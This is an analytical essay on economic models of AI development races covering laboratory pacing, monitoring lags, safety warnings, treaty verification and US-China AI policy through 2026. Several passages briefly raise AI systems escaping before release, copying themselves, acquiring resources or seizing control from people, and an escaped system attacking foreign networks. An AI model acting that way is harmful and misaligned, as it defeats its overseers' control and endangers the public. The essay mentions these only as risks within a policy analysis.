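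For *N* laboratories, the hazard reduction that makes a month's delay worthwhile is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the example, this is 3 × 0.25 percent plus 7.5 percent × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25 percent.

Now suppose a common rule sets one pace for everybody and aims to make the laboratories as valuable as possible in total. Some laboratory wins the prize at any pace, so the contest no longer matters, and the rule counts the whole hazard. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25 points. These are the results:

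| What drives the laboratories | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

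(In the second row, each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds. In the third, speed doesn't affect who wins the prize.)

In the model, takeoff finishes in less than six years even when only 0.06 percent of computing power goes to capabilities. Computing power doubles every six months, so a tiny share of it eventually becomes a lot. Extra computing power also has diminishing returns, so halving the share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish by only about four months.

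The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction due to ending the contest depends on which change we make first. If we end the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If we first make each laboratory count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

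The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that bears only a third of the harm will accept three times as much hazard for the same improvement in its odds of winning. Either force alone produces a fairly slow takeoff.

### How much rests on assumptions

*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulating American AI development, supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe under a strict safety regime. The last figure determines how productive safety research is in the model. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the growth of computing power, the discount rate and the mix of hazards.

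Discounting and the shared hazard can explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 points. Gan set the strength of the contest to account for the other 7.5, because nothing else in the model could. The results show that laboratories facing a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would need a very strong reason to go that fast, but I don't think they show that real laboratories hurry mainly because of the prize.

A simpler explanation is that the people running the laboratories think the danger is lower. Gan also tried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the reduction falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the chance at full speed were below about 11.8 percent, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capabilities even without a contest.

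The surveyed researchers' median estimate of 5 to 10 percent isn't directly comparable, because it also covers futures without a full-speed takeoff. But someone who believed a full-speed takeoff was only that dangerous could justify going fast even without a rivalry over a prize.

The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes laboratories settle on 50 percent. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month spent with a given system is more dangerous. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals spend 50 percent does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can.

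A short takeoff wouldn't necessarily end the race. In Gan's model, laboratories facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months still spend the maximum of 95 percent on capabilities if the contest is as strong as in the main example. The model does rule out a moderate race with a very fast takeoff.

Gan's laboratories build up safety knowledge, but they can't react when a rival speeds up or slows down, and they earn nothing from customers along the way. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can react to rivals but can't affect safety research. Neither model includes harm to people outside the industry, so even the common rule, which still leaves a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, sets a pace that is best only for the laboratories. The public might prefer a slower pace or no development at all.

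### What would slow the laboratories down

One laboratory can't do much by itself. If it cuts its capabilities spending to 0.06 percent, its two rivals go from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Most of the improvement comes from the laboratory's own system being less dangerous, since the chance would be about 61 percent if the rivals didn't respond at all. A smaller sacrifice does less:

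| The restrained laboratory spends | Its rivals spend | Chance of catastrophe | If everyone followed its example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When three similar laboratories are close together and one holds back slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In the example, it is worth exactly three times as much, so they do neither. The model therefore gives only modest support to the idea that one laboratory's restraint will lead others to slow down, and only when the prize is large.

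The more laboratories there are, the more a month's delay has to lower the hazard to be worthwhile: by 5 points with two, 8.25 with three and 10.6 with four. Each new laboratory in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied divide a fixed amount of resources.

Full openness would slow the laboratories as much as the common rule does. If every laboratory published its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no race. A laboratory that did more research would speed up everyone's AI, so it would weigh the whole danger against the benefit of finishing sooner.

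The result applies only to laboratories that share everything with each other. Companies that release open-weight models usually publish a finished model after a delay and keep much of the research private. Even a short delay gives a company a head start, which brings back part of the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published research without publishing their own, and people who might use it to cause harm.

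**Safety audits without speed limits** help less than one might expect. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord.

The audits could still make AI safer if they led laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories would use the extra safety to go faster, and would put all their remaining computing power into capabilities. If they used the same share for safety but followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

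Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and no laboratory changed its speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would raise their capabilities spending from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. In Gan's examples, faster development cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

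I agree with Gan that an audit doesn't remove the reasons to hurry. But a fall from 75 to 53.6 percent is still larger than a single laboratory can achieve by almost stopping. The model also can't represent an auditor who finds that a particular system is dangerous and persuades its owner not to use it. Gan says that the model doesn't measure how well the accord's monitoring would work.

A common rule would not remove the incentive to race, because a laboratory could improve its odds of winning by secretly breaking it. Agreements between competitors may also break antitrust law, although Gan sees a difference between agreeing on the pace of research and agreeing on prices.

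### When waiting makes a technology safer

Developers may also learn how to use a technology safely by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a risky military technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. The risks of deployment include accidental war and weapons that malfunction or fall into the wrong hands. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

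Waiting is risky because the rival may master the technology first. If two evenly matched states both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of losing the race. At an enmity of 0.5, defeat is half as bad as a disaster, so each state's expected loss from waiting is 0.25, counting a disaster as 1. Suppose a state could immediately deploy a weaker version that would settle the race half the time. Deploying would halve that expected loss, saving 0.125, so the state would wait only if the risk of causing a disaster was at least 12.5 percent. At an enmity of 0.05, it would wait at any risk above 1.25 percent.

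A close race can be the safer one here, unlike in the simple race of Armstrong and colleagues, where two closely matched leaders take hardly any precautions. A state that has drawn level can deploy a version it understands well, but one that is slightly behind may have to choose between gambling on a technology it barely understands and probably losing. It will gamble if it dreads losing and the gamble has a decent chance of working. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

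A state has no such temptation if it is very far behind or doesn't much mind its rival winning. So a larger American lead might make China give up on a particular technology, or turn it from a careful competitor into a desperate one, depending on how far behind China started. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may often be better than adjusting the gap, because lower enmity never increases the danger in their model.

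They also found a stronger version of the problem with safety audits. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is slightly behind. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, both states can hold back while the gap lasts. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Safety research that lowered the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

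Further improvements do make everyone safer, because the states are already deploying everything they can and cannot become less cautious in response. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with a rival power until they can make a dangerous technology much safer, not just safe enough to tempt somebody into using it. This advice matters less when enmity is high, since the states may already be using their most dangerous versions.

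## What rivals know about each other

A developer that learns more about its rival may find that it has less to fear or that it has to hurry. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge usually does harm. The most striking case is when two teams can see that they are level and drop almost all their precautions.

They do so because the better performer is certain to win, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but a state that performs better by *d* now wins with probability

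1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows, the better performer becomes almost certain to win.

Suppose two states know that they are exactly level. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *s* × enmity more than losing to an equally safe rival. The cut costs the state ε/2, because the extra danger matters to it only if it wins. The gain equals the cost when

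*s* = 2 / (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning after cutting safety 0.1 below a level rival's | Safety that level states choose (enmity 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 6 | 65% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |

Luck makes less difference when capabilities are secret. The danger then comes largely from weak states, which cut corners because they expect to be behind and change their plans only slowly as luck becomes more important. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is therefore more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below.

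Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. AI companies now know roughly how much their systems will improve with more computing power, which suggests that *m* is fairly high. On this model, openness between two close rivals could be dangerous today.

### When a rival can respond

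In these models, each developer chooses its safety once, so a developer that sees a close rival can't offer to slow down if the rival does, or punish the rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, and the threat of a race can keep both at a pace that safety research can match. The threat works only if each firm notices in time when the other exceeds that pace.

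Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh test this by letting each firm see its rival's new models only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that secretly goes at full speed can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival finds out, where *g* is the speed of safety research. With a one-year lag and *g* at 0.5, the lead is half a year of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too, but it never catches up because both firms are now at full speed.

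Take the figures from the earlier example, in which a firm's own progress adds 20 percent a year to its profits and a rival's takes away 10 percent. Pacing is worth 4 years' current profits. At a hazard of 6 percent a year, cheating is worth 3.94 if the lag is six months and 4.02 if it is a year, so the longer lag makes cheating pay. The longest lag at which pacing survives depends heavily on the hazard:

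| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If the danger is much greater, a firm has little to gain from a hidden lead. But the lags in the table are long partly because events in this example unfold slowly. If profits, safety research and the hazard all moved ten times as fast, and firms were ten times as impatient, the 10-month lag would shrink to one month.

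Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. People who can see each other's moves may also copy unsafe ones, as players did in the online race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran. The researchers then simulated a population that gradually adopts whichever strategies earn the most. When the greatest possible chance of a setback was 10 percent, always playing unsafely earned the most. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start unsafely and then respond to the opponent's last move. At 90 percent, it was to start safely and then respond to the opponent's last move. Visible moves therefore encouraged safety only when playing unsafely could give that player a very high chance of a setback.

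### What the companies keep inside

There is a lag between a developer having a model and releasing one of its class, though outsiders can't easily measure it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, and released a model of the same class for general use in June. The lag was therefore at least two months, plus however long Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

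Hidden models also matter more in reality than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a model brings no profit and poses no danger until its owner deploys it. A real laboratory can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and a model could escape before release.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who follow a company's internal research. They mention METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

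Delaying publication brings back some of the lag. But if companies had agreed on a pace, an evaluator could deter cheating just by reporting promptly whether each company was keeping to it. Rivals would learn far less about how to catch up from that than from a full account of the company's models.

### Warnings that reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes the evidence, defenders can protect themselves, but its rival may infer that the laboratory is far ahead and speed up. In the model, an advanced laboratory has more to lose from this reaction, so it withholds such evidence more often.

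Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that it faces an advanced one is at least 50 percent. A laboratory gains 3.5 from warning and pays a cost of anywhere between 0 and 10 to prepare the evidence. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. Now suppose a government pays laboratories to warn, which raises the gain to 5.6:

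| Gain from warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 5.6 | 32% | 48% | 80% |

In both rows, exactly half the warnings come from advanced laboratories. If the share were higher, the rival would always speed up, and advanced laboratories would stop warning. The subsidy therefore produces 60 percent more warnings but more than doubles how often the rival speeds up. A regulator that looked only at the number and quality of the warnings would miss the increase in how often the rival speeds up.

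Ding finds that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to give reduce the overall risk, even though some make its rival speed up. Subsidizing warnings can undo this result, because laboratories may then warn for the money. Letting laboratories also warn defenders confidentially can make rivals less likely to respond to each public warning.

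Ding's real examples show how quickly companies react to news, but not that warnings cause races. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme shortly after Anthropic's April announcement, but the programme had been running since February, and public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The link is clearer in mathematics, where OpenAI says it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumour can redirect a laboratory's research, keeping the technical details secret won't stop rivals from reacting.

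### Noticing that a rival has stopped

Firms that want to end a race also need to know whether the others have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a halt is permanent, and each firm learns of its rival's halt after a random delay. Each would rather stop second, because it can keep growing after its rival stops. If the delay is too long, neither wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster.

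In their example, if we take the unit of time to be a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year and its rival's progress reduces them by 25 percent. A race has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within a year. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years' current profits to each firm, compared with 10 if both stop at once. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If firms notice sooner on average, both eventually stop in every equilibrium.

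This assumes that each firm trusts the other to act rationally. If each fears that the other might be a fanatic who will never stop, faster monitoring can first hurt and then help. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent:

| Average time to notice a halt | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 28 months to 4 years | They may stop together or race forever |
| 7 to 28 months | They always race |
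| Less than 7 months | They may still race forever, but this becomes less likely as news gets faster |

When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, they can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for confirmation would mean months or years of extra danger. When they learn faster, waiting adds less danger, so each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof, and the joint halt collapses. When they learn faster still, a firm can stop first, because a rational rival will soon see that it has stopped and follow.

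Learning quickly about a rival can't entirely replace trust. If the delay averages a month, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 38 percent. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5 percent, both race even when they can see each other perfectly. That threshold is so low only because the race is nearly suicidal, with a hazard of 100 percent a year. With a hazard of 60 percent a year, the threshold would be about 13 percent.

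So a small improvement in monitoring could make a permanent halt harder to agree on. This problem may matter less for a pause that firms can end, because a firm that stopped alone could resume once it saw that its rival hadn't stopped.

### Could a country hide a superintelligence project?

States would face the same problem with a treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. Inspections work best when inspectors can easily tell weapons from civilian technology, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the army and the economy.

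Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests but argue that a superintelligence project would pass them. It would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable AI chips, and satellites could detect the construction. A state could keep the chips that run its military AI in separate buildings, so that inspectors of the training site wouldn't learn much about its armed forces. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips would provide further checks.

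They acknowledge in a footnote that a superintelligence project would be harder to spot if developers learned to train the system across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Either change would make the project look more like ordinary AI development.

A bigger objection to easy verification is that a superintelligence project may already look like ordinary AI development. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and they use the same kinds of chips for both. Satellite images can show how many buildings a site has and help estimate their power supply, but they can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers or training a more dangerous model. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting very large training runs whatever their purpose, but it would restrict a valuable civilian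 industry. Easy verification is more plausible for a secret government programme at a new site than for a gradual advance inside an existing company.

That leaves rivals relying mostly on auditors and controls on chips, and the tools aren't ready. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

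Katzke and Futerman are right that the tools needn't be perfect, and we can work out how good they would have to be. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival has a secret project, and that inspections would find such a project 60 percent of the time. If inspections find nothing, the chance of a secret project falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.70), or about 15 percent.

In the earlier stag hunt, a state may consider defeat as bad as catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, it needs 80 percent confidence that its rival will pause before pausing itself, and these mediocre inspections would be enough. At 11 percent, it needs 98 percent confidence, and inspections would have to find about 95 percent of secret projects. Inspections also have to find a project early enough for the state to respond, as the deployment-lag model shows.

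### The German bomb

The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared Germany, which turned out to be far behind. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb. By 1942, German officials had decided against a full-scale effort to build one during the war, but the Americans didn't know this, and that year their own project was turning into a huge industrial programme. It cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who think uncertainty about German progress was part of why the project put speed ahead of safety. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

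The American atomic bomb project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos the following month, because he had joined only to keep Germany from being the only country with the bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb on 16 July.

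By then the United States had built the factories and was still at war with Japan, so it had reasons to continue the project even without a German rival. The same could happen with AI. A company that learned that its competitors were far behind would still have customers to serve and investors to repay, and a government would still want better weapons. News that a rival is behind is therefore more likely to slow a project if it arrives before the developer has other reasons to continue.

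The mistake itself is less likely to be repeated with AI. Germany had no product that Americans could test, whereas anyone can try the models that Chinese companies release. An American government is unlikely to be wrong by years about those models, but it could be badly wrong about a secret state project or about what a company has built but not released.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union encouraged Americans to overestimate its missile force. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in October 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Around the same time, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Americans began to talk about a "missile gap", and the United States rushed to build its own missiles.

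The gap was in America's favour. By 1961, when spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev's bluff backfired because he didn't back it up with evidence. If the Americans had seen a Soviet lead too large to overcome, they might have given up. Since they could only guess, they assumed they were behind and built quickly.

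This explains the start of the build-up better than its continuation. The United States knew the truth by 1961, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Clear evidence didn't calm it in the satellite race either. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in full view of the world in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the Americans hurried to launch their own within four months. In the model, the difference is that the two countries were close in satellites, so openness led to a race. That's plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues use only one historical example for each combination of secrecy and closeness, so the examples illustrate the model but don't test it.

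Boasting about AI could have a similar effect. A company that exaggerates its unreleased models to impress investors may also convince its rivals that they must hurry, and a government that announces an enormous AI programme may do the same to other governments. Rivals may also be too ready to believe the boast. The Air Force stood to receive the missiles America built in response, and an AI company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has a similar reason to say that its competitors are close behind.

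Satellites could settle the argument over the missile gap because a missile force consists largely of objects that people can count. People can count data centres too, but two data centres of the same size may hold models of very different ability. A similar argument about AI might therefore last until outsiders were allowed inside the data centres.

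## Whether the United States and China are racing

A government can want the world's best AI without racing to AGI in the strict sense, where its main motive is to get there first. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think such a race had begun, although they saw the rhetoric moving that way. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it "far from clear" that the United States and China were racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote that paper too, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

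Motives are hard to observe, but we can compare what each government says with what it funds, which chips it buys or sells, and what it does about safety.

### The United States

The clearest official call for an American race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It called for long-term government contracts for the leading AI and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

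The commission can only advise. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is perhaps the closest thing to the commission's proposal. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is to give scientists AI tools and computing power for research, not to build AGI.

The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. The prize it describes is the world's largest AI ecosystem, which would let America set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Winning in this sense is more like leading a market than reaching a finish line, and a country could do it for decades without building superintelligence.

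Trump's own language sounds more final. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But official American references to superintelligence have become poor evidence of anyone's goals. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump ordered the federal government in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so an American official who talks about competing in "SI" may only mean chatbots and drones.

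Most of the money for American AI is private. In January 2025, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years, but the companies and their investors were to pay for it. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index put private American investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure. By contrast, the government paid for and ran the original Manhattan Project, in secret. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

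Washington's chip policy is the best evidence that it is trying to slow China. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has relaxed the rules several times. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that expected AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage within a few years would have little reason to sell its rival chips that could help it gain that advantage first.

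The United States tightened its policy again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips they couldn't import by renting them in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these overseas chips entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

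The rule will slow Chinese developers if it works, but Washington has reasons for it besides AGI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks.

The administration mostly relies on the companies for safety. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Basu summarizes it as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve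 American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This is how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect a racing state to treat rules that might slow it down. It also creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety work, which needs a government that wants to do so. Rendall and colleagues say that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Its Action Plan does call for research on controlling AI systems, and CAISI still tests models, but neither requires anyone to slow down.

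### China

China's government also wants to lead. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more specific "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan's main numerical targets are for how widely AI is used, with AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models a year behind the best American ones.

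Chinese official documents sometimes use a term that can mean AGI. After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot, so it is weak evidence that the Politburo meant AGI.

The best evidence of a Chinese effort to build superintelligence comes from a company, Alibaba. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the roadmap to argue that a unilateral American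 pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Wu made the announcement about a month before the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, not shortly after it as in their account, so the roadmap doesn't show that China would take advantage of foreign restraint. It does show that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, or at least wants investors to think so. The budget is less impressive, at about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year.

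Private investment figures understate China's total spending on AI because the state does more of the spending there. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach $84 to $98 billion that year, with more than half coming from the government. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta together planned to spend more than $300 billion, though not all of it on AI. China is making a serious effort, but these figures aren't evidence that it is sacrificing everything else to catch up.

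China's behaviour over chips suggests the same. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, as the Chinese try to build their own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If China believed the race would end in 2028, it would buy every H200 it could get, whereas if it expected decades of competition, it might accept worse chips now so that Washington couldn't cut off its supply later. Bessent has an interest in playing down the sales, but describing China as desperate for American chips would have helped him more politically.

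Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that lists the risk of AI copying itself, acquiring resources and trying to seize control from people. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, and that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. According to the Chinese account of their talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI.

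These statements are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. In Chinese policy, "controllable" AI also means AI that doesn't say things the Communist Party dislikes. The country that is behind loses less from a general slowdown, so it gives up little by calling for one. None of these statements limits how fast Chinese companies may train more capable models. A step that put China at a disadvantage would be stronger evidence, such as capping its own developers' largest training runs while American companies carried on.

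### Who is racing for what

People who think both states are racing for superintelligence can point to the commission and the chip rules in the United States and to Alibaba's roadmap in China. They can also argue that a secret state project would leave few traces, and that Chinese companies are only months behind. But if they treat a lack of evidence as a sign of secrecy, nothing could prove them wrong. They should expect a state racing in secret to hoard foreign chips and keep its best models from its rival. So far China has ordered few H200s, and companies such as Moonshot still publish their models' weights. If this continues as AI does more of the research, it will become hard to argue that Beijing expects the winner to take everything.

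Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this view, the United States is racing for superintelligence, while China wants to use AI throughout its economy. The AI Plus targets are the best evidence for the claim about China. But the two aims overlap, since customers pay for better models, and this weakens the view.

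If Beijing gave one laboratory a large share of the country's chips, or forbade companies to publish their models' weights, that would be strong evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China is not racing. It is already doubtful that the United States is racing, because its government has allowed H200 chips to be sold to China and has described the prize as an AI ecosystem.

Perhaps only the companies are racing, and governments repeat what the companies tell them. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign dangers to get the policies they wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg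 of Meta called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Governments don't merely follow companies, since they override them even when it is costly. The new chip rule limits Nvidia's market, and China's push for its own chips makes work harder for its own developers. Companies may have persuaded Washington that there was a race, but Trump has pressed ahead even though executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

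The evidence best fits the view that the United States and China are competing, but for partly different goals. The American government is trying to lead in every kind of AI and hinders China when its officials agree on how, but it leaves the pursuit of superintelligence to companies. The Chinese government is competing for widespread use of AI and independence from American suppliers, while some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. Neither government is acting as if it expects the contest to end in a few years, although the American government comes closer.

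### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments also talk to each other about the risks. At their White House summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue, but their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise match closely. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

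Nobody has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel does nothing to slow AI development in either country, but it could still prevent a disaster. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could help prevent a war.

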